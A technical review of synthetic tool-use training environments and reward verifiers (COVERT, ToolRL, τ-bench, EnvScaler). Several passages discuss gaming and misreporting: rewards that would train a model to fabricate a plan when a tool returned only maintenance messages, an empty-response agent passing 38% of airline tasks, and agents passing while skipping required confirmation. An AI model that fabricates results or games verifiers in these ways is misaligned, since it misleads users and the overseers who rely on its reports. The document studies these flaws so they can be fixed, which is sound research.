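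ToolSpace starts from more than 200,000 recorded interactions. Dong and colleagues argue that tools built around an invented database often differ from real ones. They link two tools when, for example, one call in a recording used the previous call's output. In about 6% of the links, one tool returned an error and a different tool then succeeded. Only 181 of the 804 environments have tools that change data. The rest rely on restored snapshots or replayed outputs, so ToolSpace's environment count isn't directly comparable with Agent World Model's.

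The generated code also contains accidental faults. Song and colleagues test each EnvScaler environment with 100 calls, some deliberately invalid, and keep it if at least 85% behave as expected. Wang and colleagues tolerate errors of up to 10% at each stage of building Agent World Model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed only 62.6% of the tasks, but faults in the environment may have caused some of its failures.

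Flaws can also make a task too easy. *EnvSched* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 2,550 of EnvScaler's tasks. Its system looks for suspicious actions that earn reward, replays them to confirm the problem and removes the affected tasks from training.

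## Making tasks harder without changing the correct answer

A developer can often make a task with a known answer harder without having to work out a new answer. A request for the share price of "the maker of the Model Y" is harder for a model than one that names Tesla, but the correct call and price are the same. Xu and colleagues apply this idea in a two-stage procedure called COVERT. The first stage generates and filters easy tasks. The second alters the request, the tool list or the tool output and keeps the original reference call.

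### Stage one: easy tasks

Every stage-one task has one tool and one correct call. Task generation starts from a small pool of hand-picked examples. In each round, a program draws one example and passes it to a language model, along with tool specifications and randomly chosen instructions about the subject area and the parameters. There is no working tool, so the language model writes the complete interaction, including the tool's output and the final answer.

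Each new interaction has to pass three filters:

1. A format check rejects calls that lack the required opening and closing markers or contain invalid JSON.
2. A rule check compares the call with the tool's schema, including required parameters, data types, permitted values and ranges.
3. In a model-based check, a judge model reads the whole interaction. It should accept only if the tool suits the request, the arguments follow from the request and the final answer agrees with the tool output.

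In the share-price task, the format check would catch a missing bracket, and the rule check would catch a call with no ticker. The judge should catch a final answer of $260 when the tool returned $250.

COVERT removes duplicate calls and returns the remaining interactions to the pool as examples for later rounds. This can turn a few examples into a large collection, but a mistake that the judge misses can reappear in tasks modelled on it.

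### Stage two: six perturbations

Xu and colleagues write each task as a tuple of six parts:

$$(s, u, \mathcal{T}, c^*, o^*, a^*)$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), $u$ the user's request, $\mathcal{T}$ the tool list, $c^*$ the reference call, $o^*$ the tool's output and $a^*$ the reference answer. In the share-price task, $u$ is "What do Tesla shares cost?" and $\mathcal{T}$ contains only `get_stock_price`. The reference call $c^*$ passes `TSLA` to that tool, the output $o^*$ gives a price of 250.00, and the reference answer $a^*$ is that Tesla trades at $250.

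Stage two changes $u$, $\mathcal{T}$ or $o^*$, and sometimes adds misleading or incomplete background to $s$. It also attaches a label $k$ for the ability under test and a tag for the type of verifier. There are six families of perturbation:

| Family | What changes | What COVERT keeps | Verifier | Share-price version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor tools | Tool list | Call and answer | Exact comparison | `get_company_profile` and `get_dividend_history` join the list |
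| Rewritten request | Request | Call and answer | Exact comparison | "What are shares in the maker of the Model Y trading at?" |
| Changed format | Format of the output | Call and answer | Exact comparison | The price arrives in a text table instead of JSON |
| Noisy output | Content of the output | Call and answer | Exact comparison | The price sits inside a long system log |
| Faulty output | Output | Call and label | Judge model | "Connection error" replaces the price |
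| Problematic request | Request | Call and label | Judge model | "What's the share price today?" |

The first four families keep the reference call and answer because the model can still get everything it needs. It can work out that the company is Tesla, find the right tool in the longer list and pick $250 out of the log. A program can therefore check the rollout against the stored call and answer.

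When the tool returns "Connection error", the call is still correct, because the model had no way to predict the failure. But the model never received the price, so an answer of $250 would be a guess. The correct final response is to report the failure, and a judge model checks whether the rollout does this.

With a problematic request, the stored call $c^*$ is no longer the right next step. If the user hasn't named a company, the model should ask which one they mean, but an exact comparison with $c^*$ would reward it for guessing Tesla. Other requests in this family have no suitable tool or need no tool at all. For these tasks, COVERT uses the label $k$ to determine what counts as correct and keeps $c^*$ only as background for the judge.

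Each perturbed task targets one ability, so the model gets little deliberate practice with two problems at once. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on five pairs of perturbations. At medium strength, the models succeeded on 44.8% of tasks with both perturbations and 62.1% of those with only the harder one. At the highest strength, the success rates were 20.0% and 29.2%.

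### What the replayed environment allows

During training, COVERT's mock environment can only replay a task's stored output or return a generic error. This makes training repeatable and uses few resources, but it limits what the model can learn from tasks with faulty outputs. If the stored output is "Connection error", a second identical call presumably returns the same error, so the model can practise reporting a failure but not recovering from a brief one.

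The faulty-output family also includes incorrect content, which Xu and colleagues expect the model to detect. The model can detect a negative share price, but not a wrong yet plausible one such as $287.50, because it has no second source to check in this setup. If the judge penalised the model for trusting such values, training would also push it towards distrusting correct outputs.

### Distractors that also solve the task

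The exact comparison is fair only if no distractor tool also solves the task, the rewritten request can be read only one way, and the noisy output still contains the result.

Stage two might add `get_price_history` to the share-price task. If the tool accepts today's date and includes live prices, calling it would also be correct, but the call wouldn't match $c^*$. COVERT's mock environment makes this mismatch harder to notice because it returns an error for the alternative tool whether or not a real version would have worked.

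Xu and colleagues aim for distractors that are similar but unhelpful, though they describe no test that rules out a second solution. Zhou and colleagues start only from tasks with a valid, unique correct call. This is a sensible precaution, but the perturbation that follows can still leave more than one correct call, as in their capital-of-Brazil task, where the original tool stayed in the list and still worked.

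The risk grows with the number of distractors. If each has an independent probability $q$ of also solving the task, the chance that at least one of $k$ distractors does so is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $q = 1\%$, this is about 5% for five distractors and 39% for fifty. *ToolMATH* (2026) uses 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors at five levels of similarity to the correct tools. It excludes the reference tools from the distractors, but not other tools that do the same job. The most similar distractors test a model's judgement best, but they are also the most likely to be valid alternatives.

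*PlanBench-XL* (2026) reduces this risk by creating five distractors for each of 185 working tools and including their faults in their descriptions. Each description is otherwise similar to the working tool's, but it also explains why the distractor is unavailable or unreliable. One type of distractor returns an error because it is out of service, and another returns an estimate instead of the final value. This makes the working tool clearly the better choice, but the model gets less practice with tools whose faults are undocumented.

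### Requests with more than one reading

An indirectly worded request keeps the same correct answer only if it has one reading. "The maker of the Model Y" identifies Tesla, but "America's biggest carmaker" could mean Tesla by market value or General Motors by cars sold, so the reference call would be only one of two defensible choices. Xu and colleagues describe their rewritten requests as "indirect or ambiguous", but ambiguous requests don't belong in a task family scored by exact comparison, because the model should respond to them by asking a question or stating an assumption.

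Even when a request has only one reading, several argument strings can be correct, as with "Miami, FL". COVERT's comparison allows for differences in argument order and data type, but that doesn't help here. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) instead uses a language model to decide whether two calls would produce the same result, such as one with "New York" and one with "NYC".

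### Outputs that have lost the result

When text is added to a tool's output to make a task noisier, the original result must still be there. A program can easily guarantee this by inserting the output unchanged into a log. A language model that rewrites the output may drop or alter the result, so someone has to check the rewritten text.

Zheng and colleagues ran such a check. Their tasks have nearly the same structure as COVERT's, but a working local program computes each original output. One perturbation, called evidence loss, removes information from the output but keeps the original answer as the target. For 60 tasks, a human annotator judged whether the answer could still be recovered from the damaged output. The researchers also counted how many tasks at least one of the seven models solved.

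| Strength of the perturbation | Annotator could recover at least part of the answer | At least one model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 | 23 of 48 |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 25 of 48 |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 | 1 of 48 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that systematically unrecoverable tasks do not explain the models' failures. This is reasonable for the light version but hard to accept for the heavy one. In 13 of the 20 heavy tasks, the annotator couldn't recover any part of the answer. Some of the other seven were only partial recoveries, but a model must return the complete expected result to succeed. The models could also use the original request and other context, but solved only one heavy task between them.

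Such tasks would be poor training material. Most would produce only failures, leaving GRPO with no training signal, and any rare success might be a lucky guess.

For AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues searched for the most harmful noise that still left each task solvable. This constraint is the right one, but it depends on an accurate solvability check. Noise that makes a task unsolvable does the most harm, so the search will tend to find cases that the check wrongly accepts.

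### A reference answer with nothing behind it

Xu and colleagues print three sample tasks, one of which appears to break the condition on outputs. In that task, a user launching a lifestyle publication asks for an editorial plan and gives most of the details as riddles. For example, the number of posts is the number of distinct real roots of $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6 = 0$. The roots are 1, 2 and 3, so the reference call sets the frequency to 3. The readers' birth year is the sum of the first 63 positive integers minus 27, which is 2016 − 27 = 1989, so the target audience is "millennials".

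The tool returns no plan, only maintenance messages that database optimisation is running, social media connections are stable and all planning subsystems are operational. Yet the printed answer presents the plan as ready, with 36 posts over 12 weeks, lengths of 800 to 1,200 words and eight slots for guest contributors. None of these details appears in the tool's output or the request.

A smaller problem is that the request describes one of the publication's subjects as "the state of physical and mental health", while the reference call has "wellness". "Health" would be an equally good reading of the request, but it doesn't match the reference string. The tool's schema might allow only "wellness", but the paper has a placeholder where the tool list should be, so readers can't check this or whether a distractor solves the task.

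Xu and colleagues don't specify which family this sample belongs to. The log-like text resembles a noisy output, so a perturbation may have replaced the result instead of surrounding it. The mismatch could also date from stage one, if the judge wrongly accepted the answer. If the sample is a faulty-output task, the printed answer may be harmless, because the judge should reward a response that reports the failure.

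The printed answer becomes a problem if training treats it as correct. If the comparison were strict and required the 36 posts, almost every attempt would fail and GRPO would have no training signal. A looser comparison might accept any answer that says the plan is finished. If two of four rollouts then invented a plan and the other two reported that the tool returned only maintenance messages, the invented plans would get an advantage of +1 and the honest reports −1. Training would make the model more likely to fabricate results when a tool returns none, which is the opposite of what the faulty-output family is supposed to teach.

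One defective sample doesn't show how common the defect is. Only two of the three printed samples include a tool output and a final answer, and one of those two is consistent. Even if the two were drawn at random from the training set, one defect in two would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Xu and colleagues call the samples representative but don't report an error rate for the perturbed tasks. A reader could estimate the rate by checking a few hundred random tasks.

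### Live servers instead of stored outputs

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) train on 20 working servers, with 343 tools in total, instead of stored outputs. The servers simulate services such as banking, email and share trading, and keep track of changes. Each rollout has a separate copy of the data, so changes made in one attempt don't affect another. When the model makes a valid call that nobody planned for, the server executes it and returns a real result.

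The pipeline looks up what is on a server before it writes a request, so a banking task, for example, refers to an account that exists and has money in it. A language model then carries out the task on the server, and its tool calls become the reference. To validate them, the pipeline resets the server, replays the conversation and discards it if more than 30% of the calls fail. A search that finds nothing doesn't count as a failure, so it can remain in the reference.

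Abdelaziz and colleagues perturb tasks while generating them:

| Perturbation | How often | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to 8 unrelated tools from other servers | 40% of tasks | Pick the right tool |
| Remove lists of permitted values from schemas | 30% | Infer valid values from descriptions |
| Make a request that no tool can satisfy | 5% | Decline |
| Hide a tool that the task needs | A subset of tasks | Ask or decline |

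Adding unrelated tools is a simple way to keep the reference call correct, because a maps tool, for example, can't pay an invoice. Unrelated tools are also the easiest distractors to reject. Some tools can still overlap. The collection includes both an email server and a team-chat server, and a request to tell a colleague about a meeting could fit either.

Removing a list of permitted values is riskier, because the list may be the only place those values appear. In one of Xu and colleagues' case studies, a cloud-pricing tool has a `cpu` field that accepts "single", "dual" or "quad". The field's description repeats these options, so the model could choose a valid value without the list. But the description of the `operating_system` field doesn't mention its options, "Linux" and "Windows", so without the list a model couldn't know that "Linux" is valid and "linux" may not be. On a live server,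 it can at least try again after an error.

Impossible requests and hidden tools are meant to change the correct response, much like COVERT's problematic requests. None of the four perturbations alters a tool's output, so the model encounters genuine errors, such as an insufficient balance, but no deliberately noisy or wrong results.

The final training set has 13,517 examples, of which 10,895 are multi-turn conversations on the servers and 1,500 are hidden-tool conversations. The other 1,122 come from existing collections of requests that need no call, including 806 from When2Call. A rollout on any of these 1,122 examples gets a reward of 1 if it makes no call and 0 otherwise.

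For the other tasks, a program adds up five scores without a judge model. The two largest measure whether the calls run successfully and whether they cover the reference steps in the right order. The smaller scores reward correct tool names and argument values and penalise excess calls. A task with four reference calls allows six before the penalty starts. A live server responds fairly to an alternative route, but the reward still favours the reference route because a call covers a step only if it matches the reference tool's name and has its argument fields.

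### Results on live servers

Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four models with GRPO and, for comparison, trained the same models on the same data with SFT. The third benchmark in the table, T-Eval, scores separate skills such as planning and reviewing. Each cell gives the score before training, after SFT and after GRPO.

| Model | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-Bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 / 26.2 / 29.0 | 25.0 / 19.6 / 28.6 | 76.7 / 74.7 / 78.2 |
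| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 22.4 / 26.9 | 25.8 / 11.5 / 29.3 | 78.8 / 76.3 / 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 / 22.5 / 16.8 | 15.0 / 15.2 / 21.8 | 66.9 / 72.2 / 73.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 / 29.0 / 33.5 | 24.9 / 19.6 / 31.3 | 73.5 / 75.2 / 77.9 |

GRPO improved every score, though Granite gained only 0.1 points on BFCL. It did better than SFT in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The difference was clearest on τ²-Bench, where SFT lowered three of the four models' scores.

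Some of the gains come from only a few tasks. Granite's score on τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks rose from 8% (4 tasks) to 22% (11 tasks). The average gives the three domains equal weight, so the seven additional tasks account for nearly three quarters of Granite's 6.4-point gain. Abdelaziz and colleagues also picked each model's learning rate from three candidates, and they report that two model families did much worse on multi-turn benchmarks at the highest rate. If they chose the rates using the same benchmarks, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

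The experiments don't show how much the perturbations contributed, because every training run used them. On BFCL tasks with a missing function, which resemble the hidden-tool tasks, scores rose by 0.5 to 15.0 points. Practice with hidden tools may have contributed to these gains, but two of the four models gained more on BFCL's ordinary multi-turn tasks. A training run on the same data without perturbations would allow a direct measurement of their effect.

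Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the effect of changing the language model that generates the conversations. The trained Qwen3-4B scored 29.0 on BFCL when Gemma-4-31B generated them and 22.6 when Qwen3-32B did. They describe the results as within noise. If a 6.4-point difference is noise, so are the other three models' BFCL gains, which are at most 3.7 points. Otherwise, the choice of generator matters more than they suggest.

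## Scoring a rollout against a reference call

The verifier that takes the least compute is a program that compares a rollout with the call and answer stored with the task. It needs no judge model and gives the same rollout the same score every time, but it accepts only the stored solution. COVERT, Xu and colleagues' pipeline, uses this kind of verifier for four of its six families of perturbed tasks.

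### How the comparison works

Take a simplified version of a cloud-pricing task from Xu and colleagues. The user asks what a machine with 2 GB of memory and one CPU costs. The reference call passes a `memory` of 2 and a `cpu` of "single" to the tool `get_aws_pricing`. Suppose the model generates this call:

```json
{"name": "get_aws_pricing", "arguments": {"cpu": "single", "memory": "2"}}
```

The verifier then takes four steps:

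1. It parses the text into a tool name and arguments, which fails if the text isn't valid JSON.
2. It normalises the arguments, so that their order doesn't matter and the string "2" counts as the number 2.
3. It compares the tool name and the arguments with those in the reference call.
4. It compares the model's final answer with the reference answer.

The call above matches the reference, but it may not earn the format part of the reward because the schema requires an integer for `memory` and the model wrote a string.

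Comparing the final answers is harder because they are free text. "It costs $12 a month" and "The monthly price is $12" mean the same thing, but a string comparison would reject one of them. Xu and colleagues don't explain how their program handles this. A common shortcut is to search the answer for a key value, which works only if the stored value is right. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-Bench task in which the user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The model correctly answered $708. The benchmark marked this wrong because it didn't contain "1628", a total that included reservations the user was cancelling.

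### COVERT's reward

COVERT adds a format score to a correctness score, each with its own weight:

$$R = w_f F + w_c C, \qquad C = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T}{T}$$

Here $w_f$ and $w_c$ are the weights. The format score $F$ is 1 if the rollout has properly closed markers around its tool calls and the JSON inside fits the schema, and 0 otherwise. Each of the $T$ turns with a tool call gets a correctness score $c_t$ of 1 or 0, and $C$ is the average of these scores.

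The paper doesn't state the two weights, so this example uses 0.2 for format and 0.8 for correctness. If a well-formed rollout has four tool-use turns and three are correct, its correctness score is 0.75 and its reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. If the fourth turn failed because of broken JSON, the format score drops to 0 and the reward to 0.6.

The missing weights matter only when some rollouts in a group are well formed and others aren't, which is probably most common early in training. GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group, so doubling both weights doesn't change the advantages. If every rollout in the group has the same format score, that score cancels out and the weights have no effect.

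The ratio of the correctness score to the format score could affect the final model. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward design for tool use, trained three small models with a correctness score between −3 and 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. With the correctness range narrowed to between −1 and 1, overall accuracy on BFCL was 1.2 to 6.7 points lower.

Averaging over turns gives GRPO more information than a single pass or fail, but it treats every turn as equally important. The rollout still gets three quarters of the correctness score even if the wrong call was the one that should have placed the user's order. Xu and colleagues' definition of $T$ as the number of tool-use turns in the trajectory is also a problem. Taken literally, it would give 4/5 to a rollout that made all four reference calls plus one harmless extra call, and 1/1 to one that stopped after a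 single correct call. The comparison of final answers may penalize the early stop, but the paper doesn't explain how that comparison enters the average.

### Partial credit for nearly correct calls

On a task with one call, COVERT's correctness score is all or nothing. Qian and colleagues instead give separate credit for tool names, parameter names and parameter values. Let $G$ be the set of reference calls and $P$ the model's calls, with $N_G$ and $N_P$ the tool names in each. For every reference call $G_j$, let $P_j$ be the model's call paired with it. The three scores are

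$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}, \qquad r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cap \text{keys}(P_j)|}{|\text{keys}(G_j) \cup \text{keys}(P_j)|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j}\sum_{k \in \text{keys}(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

The first two measure overlap, so they fall when the model adds a tool or parameter as well as when it leaves one out. The third counts the reference values that the model reproduced exactly. The program chooses the pairing that gives the highest total, $R_{\max}$, and rescales it:

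$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3, \qquad S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |\text{keys}(G_j)|$$

The cloud-pricing reference has one call with two parameters, so $S_{\max} = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. A call with the right memory but "dual" instead of "single" gets 1 for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 1 for the correct value. Its score is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. The table compares this with other attempts and omits the format score and COVERT's check of the final answer.

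| Model's response | ToolRL score (−3 to 3) | COVERT match |
|---|---|---|
| Reference call | 3 | 1 |
| Adds a region and an operating system | 2.25 | 0 |
| Wrong `cpu` value | 1.5 | 0 |
| `cpu` missing | 0.75 | 0 |
| No call | −3 | 0 |

Partial credit helps most when every attempt fails. If two of four rollouts give `cpu` the wrong value and the other two omit the parameter, exact matching scores all four zero and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. ToolRL's scores give the first pair an advantage of +1 and the second pair −1, which pushes the model towards including the parameter.

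A wrong call can earn a positive advantage even when another rollout makes the right one. Suppose one rollout makes the reference call, one makes the same call with the wrong `cpu` value, and two make no call. Their advantages are about +1.26, +0.70 and, for each rollout without a call, −0.98. The update therefore also reinforces the second rollout's call, which would return the price of the wrong machine.

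Qian and colleagues tested how much the finer credit matters by training the same models with a reward that required the complete set of calls to match. These are BFCL scores in per cent, first with partial credit and then with the all-or-nothing reward:

| Model | Overall | Synthetic single-turn calls | Declining irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2 → 36.7 | 78.0 → 76.4 | 56.4 → 12.2 |
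| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0 → 51.4 | 81.6 → 79.5 | 84.9 → 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 → 36.0 | 74.4 → 52.0 | 62.2 → 61.9 |

They conclude that finer credit provides a richer learning signal. That is consistent with the Llama model's results, since its calls became much less accurate without finer credit. But a sparse signal about names and values doesn't obviously explain why the smallest Qwen model nearly stopped declining irrelevant tools while still making calls almost as well. The 3B Qwen model lost only 1.6 points overall, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues trained larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but don't compare reward designs, so it is unclear whether the result extends to those models.

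Both approaches remain in use. *MATCH* (2026) contrasts ToolRL's additive reward with the binary one in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* and with a third whose strictness changes during training. *TInR* (2026) scores tools and parameters by overlap, and Zhou and colleagues reuse ToolRL's reward unchanged to train on perturbed tasks. A variant in *ToolSample* (2025) also reduces the credit for correct values when the model supplies extra values. Under that variant, the call that adds a region and an operating system would get half the value credit, while ToolRL gives it full value credit and deducts only for the parameter names.

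### Good calls that don't match

Equivalent values, such as "Miami, FL" and "Miami, Florida", are the most familiar cause of wrong rejections. Calls that differ only in whether they state a default value can also cause them. For example, `get_current_weather`, another tool in Xu and colleagues' case studies, has an optional `unit` argument that defaults to Fahrenheit. If the user doesn't mention a unit, a call that sets it to "fahrenheit" does the same thing as one that omits it, but their arguments differ. The verifier could fix this by filling in the schema's defaults in both calls before comparing them, but Xu and colleagues don't mention such a step.

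The order of calls can also differ without affecting the result. One sample in COVERT asks for the carbon footprint of a cotton shirt bought new and bought secondhand. The reference has the new shirt first, but the opposite order gives the same two numbers. In another sample, order matters because the model must look up an industry code before passing it to a tool that writes cover letters. A fair verifier would have to distinguish these cases. ToolRL ignores order when pairing calls made in the same step. However, it splits longer tasks into single steps and scores each against the recorded one, so a model that starts with the second of two independent steps still loses credit.

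In the last kind of mismatch, the model calls a different tool that also works, such as a price-history tool that accepts today's date. ToolRL gives the call no credit for the tool's name, and exact matching gives it no credit at all.

Under GRPO, partial credit may do nothing to soften these mistakes. If location were the only parameter, "Miami, FL" would get 1 instead of 3. But if two rollouts in a group use the stored spelling and the other two use "Miami, FL", the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. Partial credit helps the valid alternative only when the group also contains a rollout with a lower reward.

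There is no good estimate of how often these mistakes occur in training rewards. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 200 verdicts from BFCL's fourth version, and they disagreed with 40. But most of the verdicts that the paper examines in detail were based on the final state of a simulated system instead of individual calls, so the 20% disagreement rate isn't an error rate for call matching.

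Some evaluations add a language model to recognize values that are written differently but mean the same thing. *ToolLIFT* (2026) applies fixed rules first and passes only the remaining mismatches, such as those in dates and free text, to a model. *PluginEval* (2026) uses a judge model throughout, but forbids it from adding requirements beyond the human-verified reference call.

### An error in place of a result

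COVERT's mock environment makes wrongly rejecting a call more harmful. Suppose it applies the same comparison as the reward, and the model requests the weather in Miami with the unit explicitly set to Fahrenheit. A real service would return the temperature, but the mock environment would return a generic error, leaving the model with nothing to base an answer on.

The model can then change the arguments until it finds the stored form, or report that the tool failed. The report would accurately describe what the model saw, but it earns no credit for correctness because this task expects a temperature. On a faulty-output task, COVERT's judge should reward much the same report after a "Connection error". The model can learn to treat the two messages differently, but in the mock environment it would then learn to rewrite the call after a generic error, even when the call was fine. That habit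 could be unhelpful when a real service is briefly down and the model should repeat the same call.

### Better judgement or the reference's style?

Xu and colleagues present two case studies as evidence that COVERT improved how Qwen2.5-7B fills in arguments. In the first, the user asks the price of Amazon cloud machines with one CPU and either 2 GB or 4 GB of memory. The original and trained models each make two calls with the right memory and CPU values, but the original model also sets the region to "us-east-1" and the operating system to "Linux", which the trained model leaves out. Xu and colleagues call these additions ungrounded and the shorter calls a more faithful reading of the request.

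The schema makes both arguments optional without declaring a default for either, and prices vary by region, according to its description. If a call leaves out the region, the service still has to use some region or average, and the user may never learn which. The region the original model chose could be wrong for a customer in Frankfurt, but it is visible in the call, so the model could mention it in the answer. The case study stops before either model answers.

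Training would favour the shorter call whether or not it served the user better. The judge in COVERT's first stage should already have removed most references with an invented region, and exact matching then penalises any rollout that adds one. Not inventing values is generally a sensible rule, but we can't tell from this example whether the model weighed the options or just learned what reference calls usually look like.

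In the second case, the user wants the current weather in Yosemite National Park, "which locates at Mariposa, CA", in Celsius. The original model sends the location "Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA". The trained model sends "Mariposa, CA", which Xu and colleagues call better normalised. They argue that a weather service expecting a standard format might not accept the longer string.

They have a point about the format, because the schema specifies "City, State" or "Location, State" and the original string has three parts. But "Location, State" would allow "Yosemite National Park, CA", which keeps the place the user asked about. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) quotes a model citing that exact string as the example in the description of a tool with the same name, although it may be a different version of the tool.

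The trained model's location is tidier but less accurate. A weather service would probably take "Mariposa, CA" to mean the town. According to the National Park Service's *Weather* page, the park covers nearly 1,200 square miles and ranges in elevation from about 600 to 4,000 metres. Air cools by an average of about 6.5°C per kilometre of height, so the highest parts of the park could be about 22°C colder than the lowest. The trained model does tell the user that it is checking Mariposa, so the user can object. But if the service could interpret the original string, the original model's call would have been better.

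The trained model still set the optional `unit` argument to Celsius, as the user had asked, which suggests that training didn't simply teach it to write shorter calls. But two selected examples can't settle the question. A better test would use many requests that imply an optional value without stating it, such as a request for the price of a machine to run Ubuntu, where the call should set the operating system to "Linux". A model that had learned only to leave out unstated values would get these wrong.

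## Scoring when several trajectories are correct

Suppose a customer wants to return a water bottle and get the money back on a credit card. If the customer gives an order number, the agent can look up the order, ask for confirmation and call the return tool. The agent can also find the customer by name and postcode, list their orders, open the one that contains the bottle, ask for confirmation and make the same return. The first route takes two tool calls and the second takes four, but both leave the shop's records in the same state. A verifier that compares every call with a stored reference would reject one of the two routes.

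A fairer verifier has to check something that both routes have in common. Here are four ways to do this, with examples of the mistakes each could make on the refund:

| Verifier | What it checks | Could wrongly accept | Could wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | The records match a stored goal state | A return made without the customer's confirmation | A refund to a gift card when the customer had no preference |
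| Required and forbidden events | Listed events happened or didn't happen | A false statement about the refund that no listed event covers | A valid route that skips a listed step |
| Validation program | The final records meet certain conditions | A return of the whole order, if the program checks only the bottle | A correct return, if the program adds a condition that the customer never set |
| Rubric and judge model | A model decides which items on a checklist the rollout met | A claim that the customer confirmed, when they didn't | An unusual but valid step |

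### Comparing the final state

The bottle refund is a simplified version of a retail task from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. When the conversation between the agent and a simulated customer ends, a program computes

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored goal state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. In the full version of the task, the customer wants to return the bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. She prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent can look things up in any order, and it passes if the return is its only change to the database and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64". According to Lyu and colleagues,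 BFCL's multi-turn tasks also compare the final state with a stored one.

An exact comparison is fair only if the task has a single acceptable outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until each task had only one, for example by specifying a payment method. They also ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. That much checking is feasible for 165 tasks, but hardly for tens of thousands of generated ones.

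Even then, a pass doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Yao and colleagues warn that an agent could make the return without asking for the confirmation that the shop's rules require and still pass. An agent that also opened a stranger's order would pass too, because reading a record doesn't change it.

The check is weakest when the right outcome is no change. Some airline customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the goal state is the same as the starting state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that only returns empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

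Some much stronger models also scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on the 50 airline tasks, all run with the same general-purpose agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 30%, or 15 tasks. Since an empty response passes 19 tasks, GPT-5 must have failed at least four of those, presumably by making changes it shouldn't have.

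Yao and colleagues also measure reliability as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. For most agents, this chance falls as $k$ grows. An agent that always stays silent would still score 38% for any $k$, so it would compare even better with real agents on this measure.

In training, such a check would reward an empty output as much as a helpful refusal. If two rollouts explain that the ticket can't be changed and two return nothing, all four get a reward of 1, so GRPO doesn't favor the explanations. Developers can prevent this by penalizing empty outputs. Ye and colleagues, for example, give them a reward of −0.5.

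### Required and forbidden events

*ToolSandbox* also checks what happened before the end of the conversation. Each task comes with milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. Milestones can have a partial order. For the refund, the customer's confirmation would have to come before the return, but it wouldn't matter how the agent found the purchase. Returning any other item could be a minefield, which would reduce the score to zero. The milestones would catch the unconfirmed return that τ-bench misses, if the task's writer included the confirmation as one of them.

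In their training on live servers, Abdelaziz and colleagues get the required steps from the reference conversation. The coverage part of their reward is

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} m(g)\,o(g)$$

where $G$ is the set of reference steps. The term $m(g)$ is 1 if the model made a matching call, and $o(g)$ is 1 if that call came after every step it depends on.

Suppose the reference for the refund is the two-call route. The four-call route also includes the order lookup and the return, in the right sequence, so it gets full coverage. But only two of its four calls use a tool from the reference, which halves its tool-name score. It also exceeds the three-call limit by one, which triggers the penalty for extra calls. With the paper's weights, the short route scores 1.3 and the long one 1.175.

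When every rollout in a group succeeds, their rewards differ only because of style, and GRPO magnifies these differences by dividing by the standard deviation. If two rollouts take a short route and two take a long one that scores slightly lower, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the long route had failed. Favouring the short route is often sensible because calls take time and money, but it is a mistake if the extra calls did something useful, such as checking that an order belonged to the customer.

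Ye and colleagues score a model's tool calls without storing a reference trajectory. In their environments, a program checks which of a question's sub-questions the calls have solved. A step with $p$ calls that solve $q$ sub-questions scores $2q/(p+1)$, so one successful call scores 1, and three calls that solve only one sub-question score 0.5. The model can solve the sub-questions in any order unless one needs another's answer. Ye and colleagues chose a program partly because a judge model would bring its own biases to tasks with many valid trajectories. The method suits questions with factual parts better than tasks such as refunds, where the agent must also follow rules about what it may change.

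### Validation programs

A program that tests conditions can accept several final states. In *EnvScaler*, Song and colleagues have a language model write such programs for each task. For the refund, a program might look like this (an invented example):

```python
def refund_is_correct(state):
    order = state["orders"]["W2890441"]
    return (order["status"] == "return requested"
            and "water bottle" in order["returned_items"]
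            and order["refund_to"] in ["credit card", "gift card"])
```

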